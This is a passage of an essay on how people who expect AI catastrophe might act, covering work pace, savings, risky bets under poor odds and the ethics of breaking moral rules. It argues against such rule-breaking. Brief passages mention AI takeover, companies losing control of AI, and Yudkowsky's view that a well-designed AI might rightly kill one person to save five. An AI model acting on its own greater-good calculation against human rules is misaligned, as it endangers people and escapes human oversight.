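| Belief in climate change | Making the problem feel closer | 2.3% |
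| Support for climate policies | Writing a letter to someone in a future generation | 2.6% |
| Willingness to share information | Gloomy facts | 12.1% |
| Effort in a tree-planting task | None | None |

*The differential impact of climate interventions along the political divide in 60 countries* (2024) describes its last task as optional and mentally demanding. Participants searched through numbers for particular combinations, which took much more work than sharing a post. None of the 11 interventions increased this effort overall, and several reduced it. The gloomy facts were among those that reduced it, even though fear made people more willing to share the message.

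Belief was also a poor guide to effort. In the 60-country analysis of 51,224 people, liberals believed in climate change more strongly than conservatives and supported more climate policies, but the two groups did not differ significantly in the tree-planting task. The message about successful collective action raised belief and policy support across the political spectrum but did not get people to plant more trees.

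Environmental agencies often encourage people to calculate their carbon footprints, but this feedback did not change behaviour in the tournament reported in *Behavioral interventions motivate action to address climate change* (2025).

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025) reports three online studies in which Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi showed news headlines to 10,800 people. Headlines about AI catastrophe increased concern about catastrophic risks without reducing concern about present harms, which remained the greater worry. This counters the criticism that talk of extinction distracts the public. But the studies measured concern rather than effort, and the climate results show that concern may be a poor guide to how much effort people make.

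The climate results only partly apply to AI. People had heard about climate change for decades before the experiment, so a short message was unlikely to change their beliefs much. Many know less about AI risk and may be easier to persuade. The available actions also differ, since most people who worry about a superintelligence can do little except donate, campaign or contact a politician. A few minutes of searching through numbers is also a weak test of whether fear could sustain someone through years of research. The gap between sharing and working is the result most likely to apply to AI, because it has more to do with the effort an action takes than with its subject. A campaign that judges its success by shares could therefore seem to be working without recruiting anyone.

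The tone of a warning may affect how people respond to it. Johannes Mayer wrote a post about feeling at peace while expecting doom. One commenter argued that when someone says everybody may die but shows no outrage, ordinary listeners conclude that the speaker doesn't believe it. Mayer replied that he trusts angry people less, and that outrage could recruit many loud supporters who can't defend the argument. Both reactions are plausible, and they probably come from different audiences.

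### When to sprint

People who think little time remains may feel they should work as hard as they can. Whether they get more work done this way depends on when they burn out. Suppose one researcher works 40 hours a week, 48 weeks a year, for as long as there is time. Another works 60 hours a week for two years, burns out, takes a year off and then manages only 30 hours a week.

| Time remaining | Steady researcher | Researcher who sprints |
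|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 3,840 hours | 5,760 hours |
| 3 years | 5,760 hours | 5,760 hours |
| 10 years | 19,200 hours | 15,840 hours |

If the only possibilities are two years and ten, the sprint produces more hours on average only when the chance of two years is above about 64%. Someone who merely thinks two years is possible should keep a pace they can sustain. The calculation uses invented numbers and counts every hour as equally useful, so it overstates the case for a steady pace if the most important decisions come early.

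Yudkowsky chose when to work hardest based on the odds of success, because effort makes the most difference when those odds are middling. Ruby describes a similar idea from Oliver Habryka, who also helps to run LessWrong. A person could imagine a trade between the lives they might lead in different possible worlds, working harder in worlds where effort makes more difference and spending more time on hobbies in worlds where it makes less.

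A pessimist with even modest doubts about their estimate has more reason to work than the estimate alone would give them. Someone who is 90% confident that the chance of survival is 0.1%, but thinks there is a 10% chance that it is 50%, should expect a small improvement to be worth about 26 times as much as it would be at 0.1%. This is still no reason to work to exhaustion.

Rest can also benefit the work. Ruby recommends an essay by the researcher Tsvi Benson-Tilsen on playful thinking, which people do out of curiosity rather than for an urgent purpose, and agrees that it can achieve things urgent thinking can't. This matters especially in alignment, where nobody knows which ideas will turn out to be useful.

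### Family, pleasure and savings

Turner considered the opposite response, in which someone who expects to have ten years left goes home to spend them with family and friends. He thought people who did this would be unprepared to use a lucky break if one came. He argued that gaining skills, training researchers and building good institutions help in many possible futures, so a good plan for a world that is probably doomed looks much like a good plan for a hopeful one. He also wanted people to have fun and form deep friendships, for their own sake and because these would strengthen the community.

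Ruby separates value that people "harvest" now from value that they "sow" for later. He thinks most of the possible value lies in the future, but he argues for harvesting some today because people need enjoyment to work well, the future may not come, and those who never enjoy anything may forget what they are trying to save. When he wrote this, he had recently become a father and did not know whether his daughter would reach adolescence. His wife had written to her that they could at least hope to offer "a good childhood", which is worth having whether or not a long adult life follows.

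C. S. Lewis defended ordinary life in an essay on the atomic bomb, writing that if the bomb was coming, it should find people working, teaching, bathing the children or playing tennis, not huddled together thinking about bombs. Ruby likes the passage but thinks Lewis treated the bomb as something nobody could influence. Secular Solstice's *For Every Ailment*, a speech for a non-religious winter gathering, advises people to act on what they can control and accept what they can't, and places existential risk mostly in the second group. Ruby answers that even ordinary citizens of a democracy can lobby their governments, companies and neighbours about AI. The two positions are largely compatible, since someone can write to a legislator and still make time for ordinary life.

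Large financial decisions are harder to balance because people may not be able to reverse them. One reader of the 2022 guide had concluded from LessWrong that he should leave his job and borrow heavily for a degree in machine learning, but he could not judge whether the warnings were right. Ruby told him he should be quite convinced before taking out loans, and that the apparent majority view of a forum was not enough. Others pointed out that he could apply for grants to retrain, and that alignment organisations also needed people without such a degree.

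The less likely someone is to reach retirement and still need their savings, the less reason they have to save. Suppose savings earn no interest and someone would normally spend half of their lifetime income while working and save the other half for an equally long retirement. Suppose also that each doubling of their spending is worth the same to them. If s is the chance that they reach retirement and still need the money, they should save s/(1 + s) of their lifetime income. With s at 75%, which would match the summit survey's median if catastrophe were the only danger, they should save about 43% instead of 50%. With s at 10%, they should save about 9%.

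Even a strong pessimist should save something, because running out of money in old age would be much worse than having a little less to spend now. AI might also take people's jobs without killing anyone, in which case they would need their savings sooner.

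## When poor odds favour risky plans

If the safe plan for humanity's future will almost certainly fail, following it makes less sense than saving for an old age you are unlikely to reach. A pessimist may then prefer a high-variance action, one whose possible results range from much better to much worse than doing nothing. Gamblers and sports coaches face a similar choice when they are losing, and mathematicians have worked out when the risky option gives them a better chance of winning.

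### Why a losing side may want more risk

The logistic curve bends upwards below 50%. Suppose humanity's odds of survival are 1 to 99, a chance of 1%, and a plan is equally likely to double or halve them. The gamble is fair in log odds, since the plan either gains or loses one bit. But doubling the odds raises the chance of survival to 1.98%, while halving them lowers it only to 0.50%. The average is 1.24%, so the gamble improves humanity's chances by almost a quarter. A plan equally likely to gain or lose three bits would raise the average to 3.8%.

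Above 50% the curve bends the other way. At 99%, the one-bit gamble lowers the average chance to 98.76%. The curvature of the graph gives the general rule:

d²p/db² = (ln 2)² × p(1 − p)(1 − 2p).

The one-bit gamble raises the overall chance of success whenever p is below 50%. The gain is largest, at 2.2 percentage points, when p is about 21%. When p is 0.1%, the gain is only 0.025 points, so people with terrible odds gain little in absolute terms, although they also have little to lose.

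Suppose alignment research has to reach some threshold of quality to succeed. A conventional research programme will fall three units short on average, and its results follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of one unit, so it has a 0.13% chance of success. A more erratic programme will fall four units short on average, but its standard deviation is two units, so its chance is 2.3%, about 17 times as high. If the conventional programme were instead expected to beat the threshold by one unit, lowering its average by one unit and doubling its standard deviation would cut its chance from 84% to 50%.

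Lester Dubins and Leonard Savage analysed a gambler's version of this problem in a 1965 book. An American roulette wheel has 38 pockets, 18 of them red, so a bet on red wins 47.4% of the time and pays even money. Suppose a player has 10 units and must have 100. Siegrist, in *How to Gamble If You Must*, compares two strategies. In timid play, the player always bets the minimum. In bold play, she bets everything she has, or just enough to reach the target if that is less. Timid play with one-unit bets reaches 100 about 0.005% of the time, or once in 20,000 attempts. Bold play succeeds about 8.2% of the time.

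The bold player first has to win three times in a row, going from 10 to 20, 40 and 80. She then stakes 20. If she wins, she has her 100, and if she loses, she stakes 40 of her remaining 60. If she loses that bet too, she is back at 20. She does better than a timid player because she stakes less in total. The casino keeps, on average, one nineteenth of everything a player stakes, and a timid player stakes about 190 units on average, compared with about 34 for a bold one. On a fair wheel either player would succeed 10% of the time, and bold play comes close to that but falls short.

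Dubins and Savage proved that no strategy beats bold play if each bet has at most an even chance of winning, as *Two-person red-and-black with bet-dependent win probabilities* recounts. When the odds favour the player, small bets are better, and according to *Optimal Strategies* she can come as close as she likes to certain success by making them small enough. If red came up 20 times in 38, she would reach her goal 65% of the time with one-unit bets but only 12% of the time with bold play.

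The case for bold plans to reduce AI risk therefore depends on whether ordinary safety research is catching up with AI's abilities or falling behind. Someone who thinks it falls further behind each year is like a gambler in a casino, who loses on average with every bet, and so has reason to stake a lot at once. Many small bets make more sense for someone who thinks careful research gains a little on average, provided there is time to make them.

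People who don't know their odds may not have to guess them. In *Red-and-Black with Unknown Win Probability* (1974), Berry, Heath and Sudderth found strategies that are nearly the best possible whatever the chance of winning. This is plausible because a gambler can test the wheel with tiny bets before risking much, and a researcher can often test a plan with a pilot study. Bold play can also stop being the best strategy even when there seems to be every reason to finish quickly. *On optimality of bold play for primitive casinos* describes this happening to a gambler whose debt to a loan shark grows with every bet.

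### What teams do when they are behind

In ice hockey, researchers could measure the odds. A team that is losing near the end of a match can replace its goalkeeper with an extra attacker, leaving its net empty. Asness and Brown (2018), in *Pulling the Goalie*, used results from the National Hockey League's 2015–16 season to work out when a team should do this. With both goalkeepers on the ice, each team had a 0.65% chance of scoring in any ten seconds. With the extra attacker, the losing team's chance tripled to 1.97%, but its opponent's rose to 4.30%.

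At these rates, the move raises the losing team's chance of scoring the next goal in the final minute from about 3.8% to 10.1%, and its opponent's from 3.8% to 22.1%. This worsens the team's goal difference on average, but losing by two goals earns no fewer league points than losing by one.

Asness and Brown worked backwards from the last ten seconds, comparing at each step the league points a team could expect from removing its goalkeeper with those it could expect from waiting. They found that a team one goal down should remove its goalkeeper with 6 minutes 10 seconds left, and a team two down with 13 minutes left. Most coaches waited until the last minute or so. Compared with never removing the goalkeeper, the best timing is worth about 0.05 points a match, or roughly four points a season, and two teams missed that season's playoffs by no more than that.

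The exact times are less certain than the conclusion that coaches should remove the goalkeeper earlier. Coaches mostly did so very late, so the model assumes that scoring rates from the closing moments would also hold several minutes earlier. Most earlier models, using older data or different assumptions, put the best time for a team one goal down at between one and a half and four minutes before the end, but all of them implied that coaches waited too long. Asness and Brown calculate that the extra attacker would have to be 60% less effective for removing the goalkeeper with one minute left to be about right.

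They suspect that coaches wait because people judge them by how competent they look. A coach who pulls the goalie early and loses 5–0 faces harsh criticism, while one who pulls the goalie at the usual time and loses 2–1 can blame bad luck. Habits have been changing slowly. Daily Faceoff's *The rise of empty net goals is changing the NHL* reports that coaches now act earlier and with more success, and that empty-net goals rose from 2.4% of all goals in 2005–06 to 7.0% early in the 2024–25 season.

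One LessWrong writer applied similar reasoning to AI through an analogy with American football. A team 30 points down with eight minutes left should throw long passes, although most will fail. The defence will allow short passes, which feel productive but gain ground too slowly to win. The writer thought a world with about ten years left was one of the rare situations that call for this strategy. People who work on AI risk may well share the coaches' bias, since it is easier to justify a respectable project to a funder, even if it can't succeed, than a strange one that might.

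Basketball teams seem to make the opposite mistake. Three-point shots are riskier than two-point shots. In *Risk Taking Behavior in Tournaments*, Grund, Höcker and Zimmermann (2010) found that NBA teams in the 2007–08 season attempted more of them when behind. This was inefficient in the vast majority of cases and raised the chance of winning only for teams far behind. Goldman and Rao, in *Live by the Three, Die by the Three*, argue that a team with many possessions left should maximise its expected points, and that a trailing team should value risk more as time runs out. Two people who give humanity the same poor odds may therefore disagree about risky plans because one expects a catastrophe in two years and the other in twenty.

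Hockey suits this kind of reasoning unusually well. A heavy defeat is no worse than a narrow one, and the coach knows the options and can estimate the odds from thousands of minutes of play. The team that gambles also bears the loss itself, and it starts the next match at 0–0. Asness and Brown point out that even investors have to carry their losses forward.

### How often a risky plan has to work

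A plan to reduce AI risk comes with no measured odds, but a pessimist can at least work out how likely it must be to succeed. Suppose a plan gains two bits if it works and loses one if it fails. From a starting chance of 1%, success raises the chance of survival to 3.88% and failure lowers it to 0.50%. If the plan works with probability q, it breaks even when

q × 3.88% + (1 − q) × 0.50% = 1%,

which gives a q of about 15%. Someone who averaged log odds would demand one third.

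| Starting chance of survival | If the plan works | If the plan fails | Success rate needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3.9% | 0.5% | 15% |
| 10% | 30.8% | 5.3% | 19% |
| 50% | 80.0% | 33.3% | 36% |
| 90% | 97.3% | 81.8% | 53% |

Even a plan that would reduce the chance of success to zero if it failed would need to work only 26% of the time when the starting chance is 1%, because there is only one percentage point to lose. When the starting chance is 50%, it would need to work 62.5% of the time.

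These thresholds are harder to meet than they look, because the planner has to compare them with a realistic probability. A planner who expects a 25% chance of success thinks the plan will raise the chance of survival from 1% to 1.35%. If the true chance of success is 10%, the plan instead lowers the chance of survival to 0.84%. Under Yudkowsky's much harsher rule of thumb, an untested plan must seem roughly 95% certain in theory to have a 15% chance in practice.

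Desperate plans are also more likely to be bad bets than fair ones. A commenter on Ladish's *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs* observed that it is much easier to think of a plan that will do huge damage than one that will solve the problem. The commenter expected the essay to push most readers in a good direction, but worried that a few exceptions would be enough to outweigh the rest. Ladish replied that people drawn to rash, destructive plans tend to be bad at carrying them out. Their incompetence may limit the damage, but it also makes their plans less likely to do any good.

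The starting chance is uncertain too, which can reverse the conclusion. Suppose someone is 90% confident that humanity's chance of survival is 0.1% and 10% confident that it is 75%, the figure implied by the summit survey's median. Their overall estimate is 7.6%, on the part of the curve that seems to favour risk. But the even gamble of one bit adds 0.025 percentage points if the low figure is right and subtracts 2.1 points if the high one is. On average, it lowers the chance of survival by about 0.19 points, so this person should refuse it. The gamble would be worth taking only if their credence in the higher figure were about 1% or less.

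### How failure can get worse

These calculations assume that all failures are equally bad, but an AI takeover might disempower people without killing everyone. A risky plan that led to extinction or great suffering instead would make failure worse, even if it didn't change the chance of success.

A failed gamble can also bring the catastrophe forward. If the chance of survival starts at 1%, a one-bit gamble, which is equally likely to double or halve the odds, adds 0.24 percentage points on average. That is worth about 19 million lives in a population of eight billion, or roughly 770 million years of life if survival would give each person another 40 years. But the gamble fails half the time, and if failure brings everyone's death forward by ten weeks, the expected loss cancels the gain.

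This result depends on counting only people who are already alive. Someone who also counts future generations will consider ten weeks trivial compared with a better chance of having a future. Two people could therefore agree on every probability and still disagree about the gamble.

A gamble may destroy chances of survival that the person taking it doesn't know about, since nobody can list all the ways humanity might survive. Wizards of the Coast gives losing card players separate advice for positions that are too complex to analyse. A player who can't identify any outs should keep the game complicated, even if it means taking some extra damage, because the opponent may blunder or an unexpected combination of cards may help. This adds variance while keeping options open. Supporting several unrelated lines of AI research similarly keeps options open, whereas staking everything on one drastic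 plan adds variance by closing them, including any that nobody has found yet.

### Gambling with other people's lives

A roulette player who loses everything mainly hurts herself, but political scientists have studied gambles that mostly harm other people. In *Conflict, Agency, and Gambling for Resurrection*, Downs and Rocke (1994) analysed foreign interventions as a problem between heads of state and the citizens they are supposed to serve. A leader knows much more than the citizens about how a war is likely to go. One who is losing, and expects to lose office because of it, has little more to fear from a worse defeat. Such a leader may gamble for resurrection, which means fighting on because a victory might revive the leader's career, even though soldiers and citizens will suffer most of the harm if it fails.

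Suppose that under a settlement, the country would lose one province and the leader would have a 5% chance of staying in power. Fighting on has a 20% chance of saving both the leader and the province, and an 80% chance of losing five provinces. Fighting on therefore quadruples the leader's chance of staying in power, but it also raises the country's expected loss from one province to four.

*Risky but Rational* (Goemans and Fey, 2008) showed that leaders can have this incentive even when nobody is hiding anything. In its model, a leader stays in power with the support of more than half of the people who choose leaders, and the result of the war affects each person's support. A slightly better result changes the leader's chance of staying in power a lot near that threshold and hardly at all far from it, so the chance follows an S-shaped curve, much like the logistic one. Leaders who are losing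 therefore seek risk, even if the gamble does nothing for the country on average, and leaders who are winning avoid it.

Their main example is Germany's decision on 9 January 1917 to begin unrestricted submarine warfare. By the end of 1916, German leaders expected to lose a long war, and they feared that peace without gains would bring down the political order that kept them in power. The submarines might force Britain to negotiate, but would probably bring the United States into the war. Chancellor Bethmann Hollweg had called the idea an all-or-nothing gamble. When he asked what would happen if the admirals were mistaken, they asked where he expected to be by autumn without the submarines. On 2 April, President Wilson asked Congress to declare war on Germany.

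The admirals reasoned much like Yudkowsky's questioner, who says that everyone is doomed anyway if the scheme can't work. They assumed that the available defeats were all about equally bad. This one case can't establish how often leaders behave this way, and Goemans and Fey say it is no substitute for a test on many cases. But the records Goemans and Fey cite show that German leaders discussed the danger of a worse defeat before they took the risk.

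An AI company that expects its rivals to overtake it has a similar incentive. It may release a system before testing it properly because it would lose the race if it were cautious, while the rest of the world bears most of the risk, much as customers of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX bore losses from Sam Bankman-Fried's bets. An individual's interests can also conflict with humanity's. A forum participant suspected that humanity will survive by default but that the individuals making decisions will not. Someone old or ill might therefore welcome a risky attempt to build an AI that could cure ageing, though humanity would do better to wait.

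Pessimists who want to prevent a catastrophe have better motives than a failing leader, but they too would be risking the lives of people who never agreed to the gamble. Many of those people think survival is likely and would expect the gamble to make things worse.

Risky bets can be even worse when several people take them at once. One commenter imagined AI companies taking a bet with a 10% chance of giving them the tools for a pivotal act (a single action large enough to end the danger from uncontrolled AI development) and a 90% chance of losing control of their AI. If five companies independently took this bet at the same time, the chance that at least one succeeded would be 41%, but the chance that none lost control would be only 1 in 100,000.

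### Telling research bets from gambles with shared chances

Risky work on AI safety need not endanger anyone. One way to judge a plan is to imagine that it has failed and ask who has lost something. If a researcher spends three years on an alignment method that most colleagues think is hopeless, and it fails, the researcher loses three years and a funder loses some money, but both agreed to take that risk. Humanity loses only what the researcher might have achieved on another project, and other researchers learn that the method doesn't work. MIRI's abandoned research programme seems to have failed in roughly this way.

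If a campaign exaggerates the evidence to frighten politicians and they find out, they may stop believing accurate warnings from other people too. A commenter on Ladish's essay thought that people facing doom tend to look for extreme strategies that "burn the coordination commons", or use up the trust that lets people work together, without solving the problem. Rushing to build a superintelligence before less careful rivals do could be far more harmful than losing that trust.

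Whether failures do harm or only waste time matters more as more people take risks. Suppose 100 people each try a different long shot with a 2% chance of doubling humanity's odds, and two succeed, as expected. If the 98 failures only waste the time of the people involved, the odds become four times as good. If each failure also lowers the odds by 5%, the odds end up at less than 3% of what they were. With a starting chance of 1%, a 5% cut is only a twentieth of a percentage point, so each person could easily overlook it.

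Research can use up shared chances too. An alignment experiment may make AI more capable, or may require researchers to build a dangerous system to test. Researchers' time is also partly a shared resource when few people can do the work. If all 100 people chose the same long shot, it would have only a 2% chance of success, but if they chose 100 independent long shots with the same odds, there would be an 87% chance that at least one succeeded. Unpopular research bets are therefore most valuable when researchers spread them over many different ideas.

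Some gambles with chances that other people share may still be justified, but those who propose one need more than their own estimate that it has more than a 15% chance of working. They should ask people who don't share their pessimism to check that estimate, account for how failure could make things worse, and give those who would bear the losses a say. They should also prefer plans they can stop. A hockey coach can send the goalkeeper back on as soon as the team equalises, and a researcher can drop a failing method after a month, but a company that loses control of a superintelligence may never regain it.

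## Breaking moral rules for a large goal

Someone who lies to donors or robs a bank to prevent a catastrophe is also gambling with things that belong to other people. The argument for doing so compares the expected number of lives saved. Suppose a thief could steal $1 billion and spend it on a project that raises humanity's chance of survival by a tenth of a percentage point. That would save eight million lives in expectation, while spending the same money on malaria bed nets would save about 270,000. The theft seems to do about 30 times as much good, and far more if future generations also count.

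Hardly anyone thinks a theft is worse than human extinction, so the argument for stealing to prevent it can tempt even people who don't normally judge actions by their results. Critics answer that the argument leaves out most of the theft's consequences, that people are bad judges of when to break a rule, and that the project will probably fail. Others deny that a large benefit is enough to justify wronging someone.

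### Lost trust and other second-order effects

A second-order effect is a less direct consequence of an action, such as lost trust, imitation or retaliation. Yudkowsky's example in his 2022 post is robbing a bank to give the money to the poor. Some people immediately think of the cost of insuring banks, the chance of arrest, the damage to the robber's cause, and what would happen if everyone robbed banks for causes they thought good. Others think only of the poor people who receive the money. When someone mentions the other effects, this second group treats them as objections to consequentialism, although they are consequences too. Yudkowsky advises people who think this way to stop calculating expected utility and rely on their ordinary sense of right and wrong.

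Yudkowsky's other example is lying about how much hope there is. An imagined questioner suggests telling everyone that things are fine, which would keep the public calm and bring in resources from supporters who overestimate humanity's chances. Yudkowsky replies that if good people lie, nobody can learn anything from what they say, and they can no longer coordinate with others or among themselves. He adds that if a real chance of survival appeared, the liars would have to undo their deceptions before anyone could help them act on it.

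Lying can make a research group's endorsements much less informative. Suppose, for illustration, that a group endorses 90% of the safety methods that work and mistakenly endorses 5% of those that don't. A government that gives a new method a 5% chance of working should raise its estimate to about 49% when the group endorses it. Now suppose the group also endorses half of the methods it believes to be useless, to keep its supporters' spirits up. An endorsement should then raise the estimate only to about 9%. Until the government learns about the lies, it will trust many useless methods, and afterwards it may ignore one that works.

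A lie told to reduce AI risk can help only if humanity still has some chance of avoiding catastrophe, and taking that chance would probably require people to believe one another, for instance when governments negotiate a pause in AI development. The harm to trust therefore matters in the same cases where the lie might help. A pessimist can't dismiss that harm by arguing that trust matters only in the long term and that humanity has no long term.

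The alignment researcher Paul Christiano thinks that a low chance of being caught helps a liar less than it seems to. Christiano (2016) imagines that Alice has either a 50% or a 5% chance of noticing when Bob behaves badly. If she has only a 5% chance, she must react about ten times as strongly to deter him. She also learns more about him from each case she discovers, because she discovers fewer. Christiano concludes that Bob's expected loss is roughly the same in both situations.

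His essay, *Integrity for consequentialists*, recommends one change to how consequentialists usually weigh consequences. When he considers an action, he pretends that choosing it would show everyone he is the kind of person who does. Before repeating a friend's secret, for example, he considers what he would have lost if the friend had never told him. A campaign considering exaggerating the evidence would similarly have to count the donations and political meetings it would never have had if everyone knew it exaggerated. Few deceptions pass this test, because most require the victim's trust from the start.

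The test doesn't forbid every lie. Christiano says he would probably lie if refusing to answer a question would give away a secret. One critic objected that he had not shown his rule to be better than ordinary integrity, which is what people reward with trust. *Consequentialists (in society) should self-modify to have side constraints* suggests that people may remain suspicious of someone who is honest purely because honesty has good results, and more readily trust someone who abhors lying. Six years after proposing his rule, Christiano still endorsed it, but he had become more sympathetic to other moral norms and thought that his attempts to justify them all by their consequences had involved some motivated thinking.

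Second-order effects can also be too convenient an answer. If someone asks a utilitarian whether a doctor should kill one patient to give her organs to two others, the usual reply is no, because patients would stop trusting doctors. *Naive consequentialism as a thought terminating cliche* questions the habit of answering every hard case this way. In the example of the stolen $1 billion, the loss of trust would have to lower humanity's chance of survival by more than a tenth of a percentage point. That is plausible if the thief is a well-known campaigner whose arrest would discredit everyone who warns about AI. It is much less plausible that one small lie nobody could discover would do so much damage. Second-order effects are a strong reason to expect rule-breaking to do harm, but they can't show that it always will.

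### Why people misjudge their own exceptions

Anyone who claims to have found an exception has to rely on their own judgement. In his 2008 essay *Ends Don't Justify Means (Among Humans)*, Yudkowsky compares the human mind to a program running on corrupted hardware. Revolutionaries sincerely believe they are morally better than the rulers they want to replace, and then power corrupts them too. He suggests that evolution produced this pattern because ancestors who seized power had more descendants, whatever they believed about their own motives. If he is right, someone's feeling that they should take power for everyone's benefit is only weak evidence that they should.

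He therefore proposes rules such as "do not cheat to seize power, even when it would benefit the tribe". He deliberately avoids the wording "even when it *seems* to benefit the tribe", because people who believe their cheating would benefit the tribe would reply that in their case it really would. He still regards this as consequentialism, applied to ways of making decisions rather than to single acts.

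In *Ethical Injunctions*, written the same year, Yudkowsky calls such rules ethical injunctions. An ethical injunction is a rule against an act that you keep even when you conclude that breaking it would be best. His example is never to murder an innocent person who has helped you, because you are far more likely to have made a mistake than to be right about the murder.

The logic is the same as for a medical test for a rare disease. Suppose that only one in 1,000 of the crimes people consider committing for the greater good would be justified, and that a thoughtful person recognises 95% of the justified crimes but also wrongly approves of 5% of the others. When this person concludes that a crime is justified, they have only about a 2% chance of being right.

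People without selfish motives can go wrong too, because some violations are what Yudkowsky calls black swan bets. They usually go well but occasionally cause a disaster that the person never considered. Suppose a lie gains one unit of support 99% of the time and loses 200 units 1% of the time. It does harm on average, but after telling 20 such lies, about four in five liars will have seen nothing go wrong and will have concluded from experience that lying works.

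Yudkowsky argues against including both problems in the calculation and breaking the rule if that still looks best, because the same untrustworthy mind would do the new calculation. In the example of the thoughtful person, a second, independent judge with the same error rates would raise the chance that an approved crime is justified from 2% to about 27%. A second look by the same person, with the same motives, would raise it much less. Yudkowsky also noticed that people who claim to have outgrown their ethics always argue for looser rules. This is a useful warning sign, because an unbiased reviewer should sometimes find that a rule is too loose.

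Yudkowsky gives no data for his claim about evolution. One commenter complained that he had not shown that people with power are any more corrupt than people without it. Another thought the problem he blamed on human bias comes partly from the difficulty of predicting results, which an unbiased mind would also face. This second objection matters for AI because Yudkowsky argued that a well-designed AI with no taste for power might rightly kill one person to save five. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for its AI model Claude mostly explains reasons instead of listing rules, but keeps firm rules for some especially high-stakes cases.

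The stakes are a more serious problem for the argument. A 2% chance of being right might be enough if a justified crime would save humanity and a mistaken one would only cost a bank some money. The reply has to be that mistaken attempts to save humanity can also lower its chances of survival. If a mistake would do as much harm as a success would do good, a 2% chance would be far too low.

Yudkowsky was not sure he could endorse injunctions without exceptions. *Ethical Injunctions* retells how the Norwegian saboteur Knut Haukelid boarded a ferry during the Second World War to sink a shipment of heavy water bound for Germany's nuclear programme. A watchman discovered his team and let them stay because they said they were hiding from the Gestapo. Haukelid considered warning him, decided it might endanger the mission, and shook his hand. Eighteen people died when the ferry sank. Yudkowsky thinks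 Germany would very likely not have built a bomb anyway, yet he could not "say a word against" the decision. Haukelid risked the life of an innocent man who had just helped him, which is very close to what Yudkowsky's own example of an injunction forbids.

### Breaking a rule and failing anyway

In 2022 Yudkowsky added an argument for people who expect to fail, asking why anyone would break their moral rules if doing so wouldn't save the world. His own ethics, he wrote, "aren't for sale at the price point of failure", and he thought this made him relatively safe to be around while the world was ending. The argument has the advantage of not depending on any particular moral theory, since even a person who would steal to save humanity can refuse to steal when stealing wouldn't achieve that.

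However, this argument fits badly with the rest of the post. Yudkowsky says a project worth one bit is worthwhile even if the chance of survival still rounds to 0%. By that measure, a dishonest project can also be worthwhile without saving the world. To rule it out, he has to show that it would not improve the odds at all.

Yudkowsky believes that no extreme and unethical action would really save the world, and he wrote that he wouldn't take one unless it would. But this makes other people's safety depend on his estimate of what would save the world, and someone with a different estimate could accept his reasoning and commit a crime. When his imagined questioner says that some of his fans don't seem safe to be around, he replies that he failed to teach them what he knows.

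The argument also weakens as humanity's prospects improve. The table shows what a theft would gain if it multiplied the odds of survival by 1.1.

| Starting chance of survival | Gain in percentage points | Lives saved in expectation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.01 | 0.8 million |
| 1% | 0.1 | 8 million |
| 10% | 0.9 | 71 million |
| 50% | 2.4 | 190 million |

Someone who puts the chance of survival at 50% has over 200 times as much to gain from the theft as someone who puts it at 0.1%, but their optimism doesn't make stealing more acceptable. Even the most pessimistic person in the table expects to save 800,000 lives. The argument from failure therefore can't replace the other two. It holds only if lost trust and poor judgement cancel the plan's benefits, and those would be reasons against the theft whatever the chance of survival.

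When a planner compares many options, the one that looks best is probably overestimated. This effect, called the optimizer's curse, applies to dishonest plans too, so a planner who has considered many crimes should be most careful when one of them seems justified.

### Constraints that ignore the odds, and thresholds

Deontologists hold that some actions are wrong even when they would have the best results. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics* compares two cases. Most people would let someone divert a runaway trolley away from five workers and towards one. But almost everyone condemns a surgeon who kills a healthy patient to transplant his organs into five dying patients. On one explanation, the surgeon uses the patient as a means, since the five could not survive without his body. The worker on the side track isn't used in this way, because the five would be saved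 even if he weren't there.

Stealing from a bank's customers to fund AI research is more like the transplant, because the plan can't work without their money. The same is true of deceiving donors. A deontologist can therefore reject both without estimating how likely humanity is to survive. Deontology also explains why the customers would have a personal complaint against the thief. Yudkowsky's theory justifies rules only by their results, and the encyclopedia's entry argues that such theories cannot adequately explain these complaints.

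A moral rule is hard to defend when keeping it would lead to a disaster. In the entry's example, a million people will die from a hidden nuclear device unless someone tortures an innocent person, and an absolutist would still refuse to do it. Kant endorsed the saying "do justice though the world perish", which people who expect AI to destroy the world would have to take almost literally.

Threshold deontologists hold that a moral constraint applies until keeping it would have terrible enough consequences, at which point what is right depends on the consequences. For example, if the threshold is somewhere between two lives and 1,000, it is wrong to torture an innocent person to save two people but permissible to save 1,000. The threshold is fixed in the simple version of this view, while in the sliding-scale version it is lower for minor wrongs than for serious ones.

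Nobody has explained convincingly why the threshold should be 1,000 lives and not 900 or 2,000. Any fixed number also produces strange results. If killing an innocent person is allowed only when it saves at least 1,000 people, and 999 are in danger, it may become permissible to put one more person in danger, because the killing would then be allowed and would save them all.

If a crime were certain to prevent the extinction of eight billion people, the lives saved would exceed any reasonable threshold. The more important case is a crime with only a small chance of preventing it. If the threshold applies to expected lives saved, a threshold of 1,000 would permit a theft with one chance in eight million of preventing extinction, and a threshold of one million would permit a theft with one chance in 8,000. Such a rule would forbid very little to anyone who believes in the danger. If the threshold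 rises with the seriousness of the wrong, small lies would become permissible first.

Deontologists have only recently begun to study how moral constraints apply when the outcome is uncertain. One solution is to allow a crime only if the disaster is large enough and the crime would probably prevent it. Poor odds then count strongly against breaking a rule, as Yudkowsky wanted, but a tiny improvement in the chance of survival is no longer enough to justify breaking one. The ethics of self-defence has a similar requirement, which faces a famous objection.

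### Defence that cannot succeed

The success condition requires harmful defensive force to have a reasonable chance of averting the threat. *Honorable Survivors* (Hereth, 2022) quotes the philosopher Daniel Statman, who uses war to explain the idea. A war that achieves its goal has some meaning, but little or nothing makes up for the suffering caused by a war that fails.

Chances of success also matter when a defender has to choose between means. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Defense* (2021) describes a victim who can either kill an attacker, with a 90% chance of surviving, or break the attacker's arm, with a 10% chance. Killing seems justified, but it might not be if breaking the arm had a 70% chance of working. Jeff McMahan argues in *The Limits of Self-Defense* that defenders should choose the option with the morally best trade-off between probability of success and expected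 harm.

In 2008, Statman applied the success condition to the Warsaw Ghetto Uprising. In April 1943, Jews in the ghetto took up arms against the Germans who were deporting them to the Treblinka death camp. They knew they would almost certainly die, and one of their leaders said they were fighting for "three lines in history". Because they could not save their own lives, the condition seems to imply that they had no right to kill German soldiers in self-defence. Statman finds this shocking, as most people would, although *Moral considerations relating to criticism of the Warsaw Ghetto Uprising* discusses several rabbis who criticised the revolt.

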